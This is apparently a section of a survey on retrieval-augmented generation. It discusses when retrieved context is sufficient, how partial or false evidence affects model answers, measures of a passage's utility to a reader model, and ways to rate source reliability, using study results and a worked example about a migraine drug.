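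Joren and colleagues proposed a notion closer to Cooper's. They call a context, meaning all the retrieved text together, sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it while running. For the same reason, a context that supports a wrong answer can be sufficient.

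The examples that Joren and colleagues give are stricter than the wording of their definition. They call "Ali lives in Paris" insufficient context for concluding that Ali lives in France, because there is also a Paris in Texas, though most people would find that conclusion plausible. The context becomes sufficient once it includes the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. They also say that a sufficient context provides a definitive answer, and that one with incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient.

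To label contexts in bulk, they gave a language model the question and the context without the accepted answer. The instructions told it to write out the smaller questions that lead to an answer, answer each of them, and then give a verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 cases. With those human labels, the researchers could then look at how models behaved with and without enough information:

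| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient context | Wrong answers, insufficient context | Declined to answer, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the contexts were insufficient, so a single answer moves the figures in the last two columns by about two points, but the pattern is still clear enough. These models, all from 2024, gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of the questions they should have declined.

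Retrieval seems to make models less likely to decline to answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no context and to 66.1% when it had insufficient context. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, so the context may not account for the whole difference.

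Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On larger datasets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Some of these correct answers came from training or from a guess between two options, and others were possible because the context supplied the one missing fact. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer, which produced a 2 to 10% increase in the share of given answers that were correct.

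That fix conflates whether a context helps a model with whether it answers the question. Helpfulness depends on what the model already knows, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that whether a context answers a question depends only on the question and the passages. The distinction matters to an overseer because, when a model answers correctly from memory, the overseer has nothing in the evidence to check.

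### Missing, partial and misleading evidence

Telling a model to decline when the documents lack the answer is not enough, at least with small and medium-sized open models. Chen and colleagues gave 12 such models this instruction, and they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. A separate checker did better, using combined measures of whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together rates them sufficient. Averaged over six datasets, it ranked the sufficient context above the insufficient one in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked the same question directly. The checker runs before an answer is generated, so its result can't be affected by how fluent the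 answer is.

A label of sufficient or insufficient does not show when evidence is only partial. *CLADE* (2026) objects that Joren and colleagues put passages that narrow down the answer in the same class as passages that contribute nothing. *HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for multiple-choice medical questions. A judge model is given the correct answer and decides whether the retrieved text entails it, supports it strongly but leaves out one step, or is not useful. The middle grade is close to Wilson's notion of support.

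On one set of medical exam questions, 70% of the contexts from a single search were not useful. Models averaged 69.1% accuracy with these contexts and 71.0% without any. Chang and colleagues then had the model make a provisional guess and search for support for it, facts that would distinguish it from other possible answers, and the meaning of the clues in the question. The share of contexts graded useful or better rose from 30.0% to 82.1%, and accuracy rose to 75.0%. Searching for what distinguishes the possible answers evidently finds better evidence than searching for the topic. However, the grades count only support for the correct answer, so they don't measure how well the method would find evidence for another answer.

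A context can also be complete but wrong. Setiawan took passages that contained the correct answer, replaced it with a false one of the same type, and put each altered passage among four that contained no answer. In one passage, the actress Anne Archer replaced the singer Tami Lynn. Setiawan told three small models to decline if the information was insufficient. They answered no more than 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when they had the altered passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

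Setiawan counts all these answers as failures. But the altered context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it gives a plausible answer and nothing in it points to another. The models did roughly what the instruction asked, and a person who saw only those five passages might have done the same. Setiawan also tried having the model answer from memory and decline if that answer conflicted with the one from the passages. This cut the rate to 13.3% but lost many correct answers.

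When the contradiction is in the context, a careful reader can at least notice it. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 detected every inconsistency in its tests, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. Fact-checking systems have had similar trouble. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no entrant in the second round of the AVeriTeC shared task scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

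Treating conflicting evidence as insufficient also has a drawback. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a judge trained to call a pool of papers sufficient only when its findings look settled, and warns that this label does not mean the evidence is strong. The judge can label a single weak study sufficient if no other study in the pool contradicts it, but not two excellent studies that disagree.

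This matters more once a system uses sufficiency to decide when to stop searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies after surgery. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so a checking agent reports the gap and the system searches again for rashes. This is better than answering only two of the three parts. But if such a system were given the migraine question and its first search returned A, B and F, it would find nothing missing, because the encyclopedia entry describes the drug and the seller's page and the news story both say that it works. The system would then stop without finding the trial report, which would make this sufficient context contradictory.

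### Evidence about evidence

Selecting answer-bearing passages admits B, C and F alike. It excludes D, the retraction notice, and E, the methods paper, although both are reasons to trust B less.

The probabilistic definition can represent this. Let h be the hypothesis that the drug reduces migraine days, and suppose that a doctor starts at 50%. The doctor knows that F copies B, and suspects that the study behind B was unblinded. With invented figures, the doctor's probability for h might change as follows:

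| Passage | Bears an answer? | P(h) after this passage alone | P(h) after this passage and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, encyclopedia entry | No | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B, seller's page | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C, large registered trial | Yes | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| D, retraction notice | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E, methods paper | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| F, news story rewriting B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Read alone, D and E leave the doctor's probability at 50%. After B has raised it to 70%, D brings it back to 50% and E brings it halfway back. F bears an answer but doesn't change the probability for someone who has already read B. C, D and E do change it for that reader, but a filter for answers would let through only one of them.

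C and D count against B in two different ways, which the philosopher John Pollock named. C is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. D is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. Looking red is no longer a good reason to think that the object is red, but the light doesn't show that it is some other colour. In the same way, the retraction doesn't show that the drug fails, and a doctor would be wrong to conclude that it does.

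Cooper's definition cannot account for undercutting, because adding a premise never cancels an entailment. If B entails that the drug works, then B and D together entail it too. Support, unlike entailment, can disappear when new information arrives, which is probably the best reason to prefer Wilson's version. The drawback is that relevance then depends on what else the reader has seen, as it did in Harter's account.

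Selection by answers could still find D and E if a search agent asked follow-up questions about B. The agent Rashtchian and Juan describe already writes follow-up searches, but it bases them on parts of the user's request that it has not covered, and the person who asked about migraine days never mentioned retractions.

The system would have to raise such questions unprompted. This is easy for retractions, since it can run the same check on every study a passage cites. Blinding, funding, dosage and the number of patients who dropped out all need separate questions, and no list of questions will include an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Other evidence might also undercut each reply. The methods paper could contain an error, for example, so a builder has to decide how many rounds of checking to run for a question about migraine.

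## Utility to the model

How many rounds of checking a question deserves depends on what more evidence would be worth to the person asking, and logic can't settle that. Mizzaro explains that Cooper separated logical relevance from utility, the usefulness of a document to the searcher, and argued that evaluations of retrieval systems should measure utility. Besides the document's subject, utility depends on factors such as its accuracy, its credibility, how recent it is and what the searcher has already read. A second copy of the trial report is as logically relevant to the migraine question as the first, but it is no use to a doctor who has just read the first.

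Utility is hard to measure. *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (Cooper, 1973) argued that the user's own estimate would be a near-ideal measure if one could quantify it. The sequel, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (Cooper, 1973), expressed that estimate as the number of dollars users would pay to use the system. Cooper granted that nobody could run this procedure in practice. It would also measure what users believe about their results, so a patient cheered by the seller's page might pay more for it than for the trial report.

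Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, replied that a better measure is how much the search improves the user's performance of a task. By that standard, the seller's page does harm if it leads the patient to take a drug that doesn't work, even if the patient was pleased to find the page. Soergel also concluded that the value of recall varies with the task. A patient may need only one good trial, while a regulator may need all of them.

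### The argument for serving the model

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to language models in their tutorial *Beyond Relevance*. Their conclusion that retrieval should aim at utility to the model rests on four premises:

1. Topical relevance was only ever a substitute for utility, which systems could not observe directly.
2. In RAG, the model uses the retrieved documents, and the person uses the answer.
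3. The value of a document therefore lies in how much it improves the answer.
4. That improvement is easier to measure than usefulness to a person, because one can score an answer for correctness or compute how likely the model was to produce the right one.

Cooper would have accepted premise 1, but Buckland (1983), in *Relatedness, relevance and responsiveness in retrieval systems*, denied that utility can measure retrieval. Suppose someone submits a query about chocolate, cholesterol and heart disease, and dies of a heart attack before the results arrive. The search has benefited nobody, yet the system returned what it would have returned to a living user. Benefit therefore measures the retrieval together with whatever the user does with it. Buckland didn't object to measuring the two together, provided that one says so. But a builder who does this can't tell from a fall in the score whether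 the retriever or the reader model is at fault.

Buckland also pointed out that a neutral property can be a good predictor of utility, just as the time since a bus was last serviced predicts which buses need attention. Topicality could therefore be a good predictor of utility even though it is only a substitute for it. The experiments with distractors are a stronger reason to doubt that topicality predicts utility well.

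Premise 2 is right about most use of these systems, since few people open the sources. But it leaves out the overseer, who has a use for the documents that the model doesn't share. Buckland asked whether the users' values or the service providers' should decide what counts as a benefit. The tutorial defines utility to the model as an improvement in answer quality, "such as answer correctness", and whoever writes the test decides what quality means.

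Premises 3 and 4 can be tested experimentally. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether better evidence leads to better answers, using 18 topics from a public evaluation of RAG systems. They had GPT-4.1 grade retrieved passages on whether they supported an answer, then replaced those that failed with lower-ranked passages that passed. For comparison, they removed similar passages at random. Two annotators then read samples without knowing how the filter had treated each passage. Of 15 passages that the filter kept and the random procedure removed, each annotator found evidence for an answer in 14. Of 15 that the filter removed and the random procedure kept, one annotator found evidence in 11 and the other in 12.

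The filter had modestly improved the evidence. A model then wrote answers from the filtered and unfiltered evidence, and two other models scored the answers by the share of vital facts they fully supported. Filtering raised the score by 0.0289 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Qwen3-30B was the judge, but changed it by −0.0003 when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers. The judges agreed on only 8 of the 18 topics about whether filtering had helped.

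This result supports premise 3 to some extent. If good evidence doesn't reliably produce good answers, then a builder who cares about answers has to measure them. Ghosh and colleagues also tried to predict answer quality on new topics from retrieval scores, and all 60 of their linear models did worse than guessing the average. But the disagreement between the judges counts against premise 4. Utility to the model is easy to measure when a question has one short answer that somebody has written down. For a report on a broad topic, how useful the evidence is, and even whether it is useful at all, can depend on the judge.

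How useful a passage is to a model also depends on the prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues chose retrievers by how well their passages supported answers, rather than by conventional relevance, the answers did not improve under the standard prompt. When the prompt also told the model to cover more of the distinct facts in the passages, the two judges' scores rose by 0.0583 and 0.0324.

### The gain from one passage

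A more exact definition comes from Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study that shares three authors with the tutorial. The utility of a passage d to a reader model L on a question q is

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, no passage))

Here L(q, d) is the model's answer when it has the passage, and L(q, no passage) is its answer from memory. Acc is 1 if the answer contains an accepted answer as a string and 0 otherwise. The measure is Soergel's, with the model in place of the user and answering a test question as the task.

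One model, asked when the director of *Parasite* was born, answers "1970" from memory and "1969" after reading that Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969, so the passage's utility is 1 − 0 = 1. A model that can't identify the film's director may still answer incorrectly after reading the same passage, which gives 0 − 0 = 0. For a model that already answers correctly without the passage, the utility is 1 − 1 = 0. A passage that makes this last model answer incorrectly has a utility of 0 − 1 = −1.

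This kind of harm is common. When Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, received 20 retrieved passages at once, it gave wrong answers to 14.6% of the real Google queries it had answered correctly without any passages.

For the migraine question, suppose that a model repeats whatever answer a passage gives and otherwise keeps its own. (A person would have to score the answers, because the string test doesn't work for yes-or-no questions.) The utilities then depend on what the model believes at the start and what the answer key says:

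| Passage | Model believes yes, key says no | Model believes yes, key says yes | Model believes no, key says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, encyclopedia entry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, seller's page | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C, large registered trial | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D, retraction notice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, methods paper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, news story rewriting B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first case, utility selects only the trial report, which is a better result than topicality or a filter for answers produced. D and E score zero throughout, because the formula tests each passage alone and these two matter only when shown with B.

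### Training toward the answer

A retriever can learn which passages are useful from the reader model. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) paired a question with each retrieved passage and computed how likely a language model was to produce the known answer. Suppose the probabilities for three passages are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.14. Their sum is 0.20, so the passages' shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. The retriever's own scores, also converted to shares, might be 50%, 30% and 20%. Training moves the retriever's shares closer to the model's. The method needs only questions and their answers, with no passage labels.

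Izacard and colleagues compared this signal with three others. One measures how much less likely the answer becomes when a passage is removed from the set, so a passage that repeats the rest gets little credit. Another uses attention, the weight the model gives to each passage as it writes. The resulting system, with 11 billion parameters, answered 42.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, after training on only 64 examples. That was almost three points better than PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval.

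Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, used likelihood to train a retriever for models that they could reach only through an API. They took 800,000 stretches of 256 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and academic papers, and treated the second half of each stretch as the known answer. They retrieved passages using the first half and scored each passage by how likely it made the second half. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the trained retriever improved text prediction by 7.7% on average, compared with 4.7% for the untrained one.

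This training rewards a passage for helping to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If the first half of a web page is about whether the drug reduces migraine days and the second half copies the seller's claim, the seller's page will be the most useful passage in the corpus for predicting the second half.

Search agents learn from a reward at the end of a run. *Search-R1* (2025) lets a model search any number of times while it reasons, and rewards only the outcome. Its average relative improvement over ordinary RAG was 41% with one model and 20% with another. *ReSearch* (2025) bases part of the reward on following the required format and the rest on the final answer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the words it shares with the accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "Gerald Hatten Buss" and the agent writes "Jerry Buss", one of the agent's two words matches,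 so precision is 1/2. The match covers one of the three accepted words, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4.

With such rewards, an agent that finds the trial report gets no more reward than one that guesses the same answer. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) raised the question of whether also rewarding useful retrievals along the way would help.

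More recent work uses the final answer to train the components that select passages. *LURE-RAG* (2026) trains a lightweight reranker on utility scores from a language model. *Agentic-R* (2026) trains the retriever of a search agent, scoring each passage on its relevance to the agent's current query and on whether the agent reaches the correct final answer using it. It alternates between training the agent and training the retriever, so that each adapts to the other. The score probably has to include relevance to the query because the final answer depends on many searches, and a good passage may get no credit if a later search goes wrong.

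### Different models, different useful passages

A retriever trained on one model's answers is worth training only if the same passages are useful to other models. In their study of LLM-specific utility, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1-8B and with Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Of their six datasets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO-FQA mostly need one fact per question, HotpotQA and 2WikiQA often need several, and FEVER consists of claims to verify. The main comparison covered only the first three because the formula evaluates one passage at a time.

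For each question, they drew candidates from three pools: the top 20 passages from a dense retriever, the passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence, and the two combined. They asked each model the question without a passage and then with each candidate alone, and kept the candidates with positive utility. The model then answered from all of its useful passages together. These are the results on Natural Questions:

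| Evidence | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.24% | 24.71% | 30.38% | 34.54% |
| Top 20 retrieved | 58.12% | 58.41% | 60.73% | 64.08% |
| Top 20 plus human-chosen | 61.16% | 59.89% | 63.62% | 67.36% |
| Human-chosen | 70.46% | 67.32% | 71.55% | 73.60% |
| Useful, from the top 20 | 76.17% | 74.59% | 76.84% | 78.39% |
| Useful, from the human-chosen | 76.98% | 74.02% | 76.45% | 79.17% |
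| Useful, from both | 80.30% | 78.60% | 80.68% | 82.16% |

Llama's accuracy was nine points lower with the human-chosen passages mixed with 20 retrieved ones than with the human-chosen passages alone. The retriever had also found most of the information needed to answer. With only the useful passages from the top 20, accuracy was 18 points higher than with all 20, and higher than with the human-chosen passages. Llama's results followed the same order on the other two datasets, although on TriviaQA the gap between the human-chosen passages and the best useful set was only about six points.

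These gains aren't available to a working system, because it has no answer key for a new question. Zhang and colleagues used the answer key to identify the useful passages. They kept a passage only if the model had answered correctly with it, so the 80.30% is an upper bound on what choosing passages one at a time from this pool could achieve.

To see how close a system can come without the answer key, they had each model pick useful passages by its own judgment. In the best methods, the model first wrote a provisional answer from the retrieved passages, then used that answer to choose among them. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 59.0% with its own selection from the top 20 passages. This was about one point higher than with all 20, out of a possible gain of 18 points. Llama did slightly better with selections by any of the Qwen models, which suggests that the models recognised passages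 that would help any reader.

They also had the models rank the passages. Ranking by the probability of the provisional answer given each passage improved on the retriever's order, but ranking by attention made it worse. The provisional answer is a weak point of these methods. Given A, B and F, a model would provisionally answer that the drug works, and the passages that best support this answer are the seller's page and the copy of that page.

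Only about half of the human-chosen passages were useful to a given model on Natural Questions and MS MARCO-FQA. The annotators hadn't chosen many of the passages that were useful. Zhang and colleagues inspected these unchosen passages by hand and found that most helped answer the question, so the annotators may never have seen them.

The useful sets also transferred poorly. The next table shows how three of the models did on Natural Questions with each model's useful passages from the top 20:

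| Passages useful to | That model's accuracy with no passages | Llama's accuracy with them | Qwen3-8B's | Qwen3-14B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 65.9% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4% | 65.5% | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5% | 64.4% | 58.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.2% | 76.2% | 55.0% | 60.9% |

Each model did best with its own set, next best with the human-chosen passages, and worst with another model's set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful evidence has to suit the particular model, and they attribute the weak results with Llama's sets to the difference between model families.

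The formula suggests a simpler explanation for much of this. If a model already answers a question correctly, no passage can raise its accuracy, so its useful set for that question is empty. A second model that borrows the set presumably has nothing to read and must answer from memory. Sets from a model that answers more questions correctly from memory should therefore be empty more often and help other models less. The borrowed sets rank in that order in all three columns. Qwen3-8B had the lowest accuracy from memory and provided the best sets for the other two models, while Llama had the highest and provided the worst. Human-chosen sets include passages even for questions a model can already answer, which would explain why they work fairly well for every model.

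So the poor transfer may be due more to differences in what models know than to differences in how they need evidence to be written. The results from *REPLUG* also suggest this. Shi and colleagues trained their retriever on the likelihoods of a single model, GPT-3 Curie, and it improved all eight models they tested, which ranged from 117 million to 175 billion parameters. Replacing the reader model would lose some of the benefit of such training, but probably not most of it.

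### Objections and replies

**Errors in the answer key.** Like labels based on the expected string, utility inherits errors in the answer key. If an outdated key says that the drug works, the trial report has a utility of −1 to a model that would give the same answer without it. The keys in these experiments may also contain errors. MS MARCO gives its answers as whole sentences, so Zhang and colleagues made its key by having Qwen3-32B, one of the four models under test, extract a short answer from each.

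A defender can fairly reply that every trained retriever depends on somebody's labels, and that scattered errors mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. That doesn't cover errors that run in one direction, as when the answer keys are all out of date or all repeat a popular mistake.

*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) scores utility without a key of accepted answers. It used scores from a 32-billion-parameter model to train a smaller one to rewrite queries, and the rewritten queries also worked well with a retriever not used in the training. But the scores depend on the scoring model's own assessment of what helps. If that model would answer that the drug works, its scores may well have the same bias as the outdated key.

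A model that answers correctly from memory gets no utility from any passage, so a system that selects by utility has no reason to show one. Llama answered 75.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without passages, so nothing in the corpus counts as useful to it for those questions. The problem grows as models improve, because a model that knows more needs less evidence, while its overseer needs as much as before.

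Patrick Wilson observed in 1968 that readers may have no interest in a document if they already know its contents. This lack of interest does no harm when the reader is also the person who has to be convinced, but the formula measures utility only to the model.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passages can still ground an answer, make it more robust and help people trust it when the model would have been right anyway, but they leave these benefits to future work. Measuring likelihood instead of accuracy would give such passages a little credit. If a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.95, its utility is 0.25 even though the answer stays the same. But the possible gain shrinks as the model becomes more certain, and a model's certainty is not evidence for anyone else. A more promising approach is to select what the model reads by utility and choose citations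 for the overseer by a separate rule. The system would then need a second notion of relevance, and the passages it displayed might not be the ones that produced the answer.

Some human-chosen passages contain the right evidence and still don't help a given model. Zhang and colleagues found that these passages had higher perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, than the ones that helped. The difference was largest on Natural Questions. A passage's utility therefore seems to depend on how predictable its writing is, as well as on the quality of its evidence. A retriever trained on utility could learn to rank a smooth summary above the technical report it summarizes, even when the summary leaves out the report's qualifications.

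The preference is arguably justified, because evidence a model can't follow won't improve its answer. The finding is also only a correlation, and the helpful passages may have differed in other ways, such as by stating the answer more directly. The passages were less surprising to larger Qwen models, which also made better use of human-chosen evidence on questions they couldn't answer alone, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

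The advantage of pages that models read easily may not disappear, because anyone who writes for a corpus can adapt to what models read easily, and a seller has more freedom to do so than researchers reporting a trial. The formula gives a false page no credit for being easy to read when the answer key is right, but it doesn't limit that advantage when the key is wrong or missing.

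## Source reliability

A patient who learned that the drug's seller had written a page praising the drug would discount the page. None of the selection rules discussed so far can do this without an answer key. Selecting by source reliability means judging how accurate a source is on the matter in question, and the passage itself seldom contains the information needed to judge that.

### Four senses of "a good source"

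People who call a source good may mean that it is reliable, credible, authoritative or popular. Reliability depends only on the source and the facts, not on anyone's opinion of it. Credibility is how believable a source seems to a particular person, so a patient may find a page credible when a statistician does not. A source is authoritative if others accept its claims, and popular if it has many readers, links or citations.

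A source can have expertise, authority or reliability without having the others. Patrick Wilson pointed out that the last person on earth could be an expert on survival but not an authority, because nobody would be left to take the advice. Astrologers are authorities to their clients without being reliable. Wilson also held that reporting a book's popularity is not the same as evaluating it, even when its admirers are experts. A librarian can report which books on Cretan history historians rate most highly without judging the books, because the ratings are a fact about historians.

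White thinks this is too strict. Wilson once recommended Nehru's *Discovery of India* as the one book to read on India. The book has since received about 3,000 citations, and White takes this as support for the advice. Popularity among people who know a subject is surely some evidence of quality. It is much weaker evidence when people copy one another, as when dozens of sites rewrite a seller's claim.

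### Cognitive authority

Wilson's *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983) is about how people decide whom to believe. Most of what anyone knows comes from the word of others, yet philosophers had concentrated on knowledge from direct experience. The book's central concept is cognitive authority, which Wilson defines as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper". The word "cognitive" distinguishes it from the authority of a manager or an official, who can compel people to act.

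Cognitive authority is a matter of degree and is limited to particular subjects, which may be as broad as genetics or as narrow as the stamps of Antigua. A drug's seller may well be an authority on what a tablet contains and what it costs, but still deserve little influence over what others believe about whether it works.

People without expertise can seldom test an authority's claims. According to White, Wilson thought they decide what to believe in other ways. They may trust a neurologist because of her occupation, or because of her reputation among the public or among friends. If they know a little about the subject, they may find a claim plausible. They may look at the person's success at tasks related to the claim, which White considers probably the best test. Or they may believe someone because of a personal tie, as a mother believes her son.

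Apart from performance, these are mostly reasons for finding a source credible, and an astrologer can satisfy several of them. Wilson took up the objection that some people become authorities by telling the credulous what they want to hear. The definition allows for this, because the influence only has to seem proper to the person influenced. Dictionaries and atlases raise a different difficulty, since they deserve great authority but few readers could name an author. Their authority presumably comes from the publisher, and most attempts to rate sources for a retriever likewise use the website or the type of publication.

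Wilson thought librarians lacked the knowledge to vet most texts themselves, but could be "authorities on authorities" who know the standing of authors and standard works. An AI system that rates its sources does much the same job.

### Why the same words carry different weight

On Wilson's account of evidence, a passage is relevant if it changes the probability of a belief. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a hypothesis h and a report r,

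odds of h after r = odds of h before r × P(r if h is true) / P(r if h is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a trial reports "works" with probability 0.9 if a drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. That report multiplies the odds by 9. A seller says "works" with probability 0.95 if the drug works and 0.90 if it doesn't, since sellers praise nearly everything they sell, so the seller's report multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. For a reader who starts at 50%, the possible reports have these effects:

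| Report | Probability if the drug works | Probability if it doesn't | Odds multiplied by | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: "works" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Trial: "doesn't work" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Seller: "works" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Seller: "doesn't work" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 33% |

If a seller said "works" equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the seller's page would be irrelevant by Wilson's definition, even if it matched the question closely and answered it plainly. A passage's relevance as evidence therefore depends partly on the reliability of its source. Tests for topic or for an answer string can't distinguish the trial from the seller here, because they examine only the words and both sources say "works".

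The likelihood ratio also differs from accuracy. If nine in ten of a seller's drugs work, a seller who praises all of them is right 90% of the time, but the praise doesn't help anyone tell which drugs work. A builder who scored sources by accuracy alone would rate this seller highly. A single score per source is also not enough, because if the seller ever admitted that a drug fails, that would change a reader's belief much more than the usual praise does.

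The doctor in the earlier example raised the estimate from 50% to 70% after reading the seller's page, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. That was reasonable only because the page cited a study. The retraction notice and the methods paper are evidence about how large the odds multiplier should be, so neither affects the doctor's estimate when read alone.

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the reports are independent of each other, given the truth. About 41 independent sellers of this kind would together provide as much evidence as one trial, but copies of one seller's page would count as a single report.

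### Helpful and harmful results

Nobody has such probabilities for web sources, so researchers have used cruder measures. From 2019 to 2022, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, included a track on health decisions. Most search evaluations give a wrong document a score of zero at worst. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, explain that this track counted incorrect documents as harmful, so systems had to keep them out of the top results. Each topic was a question about whether a treatment helps, such as whether to put ice on a burn (the organisers' answer was no). Participants searched more than a billion web pages.

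TREC (2021) told its assessors to imagine someone with a medical question and to judge whether each page was useful for answering it, whether the page supported the treatment or advised against it, and how credible it was. The assessors were not to consult the official answer. The organisers then compared the page's position with that answer and placed the page on a scale:

| Preference value | Kind of page |
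|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | Useful and correct, with higher values mainly for greater credibility |
| 1 to 6 | Useful, but takes neither side |
| 0 | Not useful |
| −1 | Incorrect, with low credibility |
| −2 | Incorrect, with good credibility |
| −3 | Incorrect, with excellent credibility |

On this scale, credibility makes a correct page better and an incorrect page worse, presumably because readers are more likely to believe a credible page. The scale makes sense only if some credible pages are wrong.

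To score a system, the track used a measure called compatibility, which is higher the more closely a ranking resembles an ideal one. It measured each ranking against an ideal list of helpful pages and against a list of harmful ones, and subtracted. These are some results from 2021 (the differences come from unrounded scores, except in the last row):

| System | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
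| BM25 over all pages | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| BM25 over a curated collection of health pages | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Combined models of usefulness, position and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
| Medical reranker | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Rerankers, with the question reworded by hand to fit the official answer | about 0.298 | about 0.040 | about 0.258 |

Ordinary word matching was better at finding harmful pages than helpful ones. Restricting the search to better sources improved both scores, but much less than building the right answer into the question did. Source ratings are for people who don't have the right answer, so the result from building it in is more of an upper limit than a rival method.

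Some later systems came closer to that ceiling on their own. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues) reports that the best automatic entry, which had no access to the official answers, scored 0.350 for helpful pages and 0.089 for harmful ones, compared with 0.199 and 0.149 for BM25 on the same topics. The group behind that entry also submitted predictions of the answers, apparently made with GPT-3, and its best set of predictions was right on 86% of the topics. A model's knowledge may therefore have replaced part of the work that people did in 2021.

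One of the 2022 topics asked whether WD-40, an oil-based lubricant, helps with arthritis. The organisers answered no, citing a page on the manufacturer's website. A rule that penalised all sellers' pages would have penalised this one, even though a seller is fairly credible when it denies that its product has a benefit.

Subtracting the harmful score from the helpful score can also make a system that finds very little look good. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) describes a run with a helpful score of only 0.006 and a difference of −0.016, which was better than BM25's, and notes that the run retrieved neither helpful nor harmful pages.

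Judging credibility from the text of a page proved difficult. *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (2021) scored pages by their resemblance to a reference text that met four criteria for good health journalism, a style that a seller can also imitate. The best combination of scores had a difference of 0.018, against 0.013 for plain BM25, and the paper concluded that the criteria were probably ineffective.

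Researchers have since used the collections to test language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) pairs their questions with helpful and harmful pages, though only 22 questions from 2020 and 27 from 2021 had both.

### A fixed rating for each type of source

A builder who can't judge the text can rate the kind of place it came from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity to the query by a prior, a number fixed in advance for its type of source:

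score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

The reliability weight λ, which multiplies a source's similarity score, is set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 therefore scores 0.45, just below the 0.475 for a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.50.

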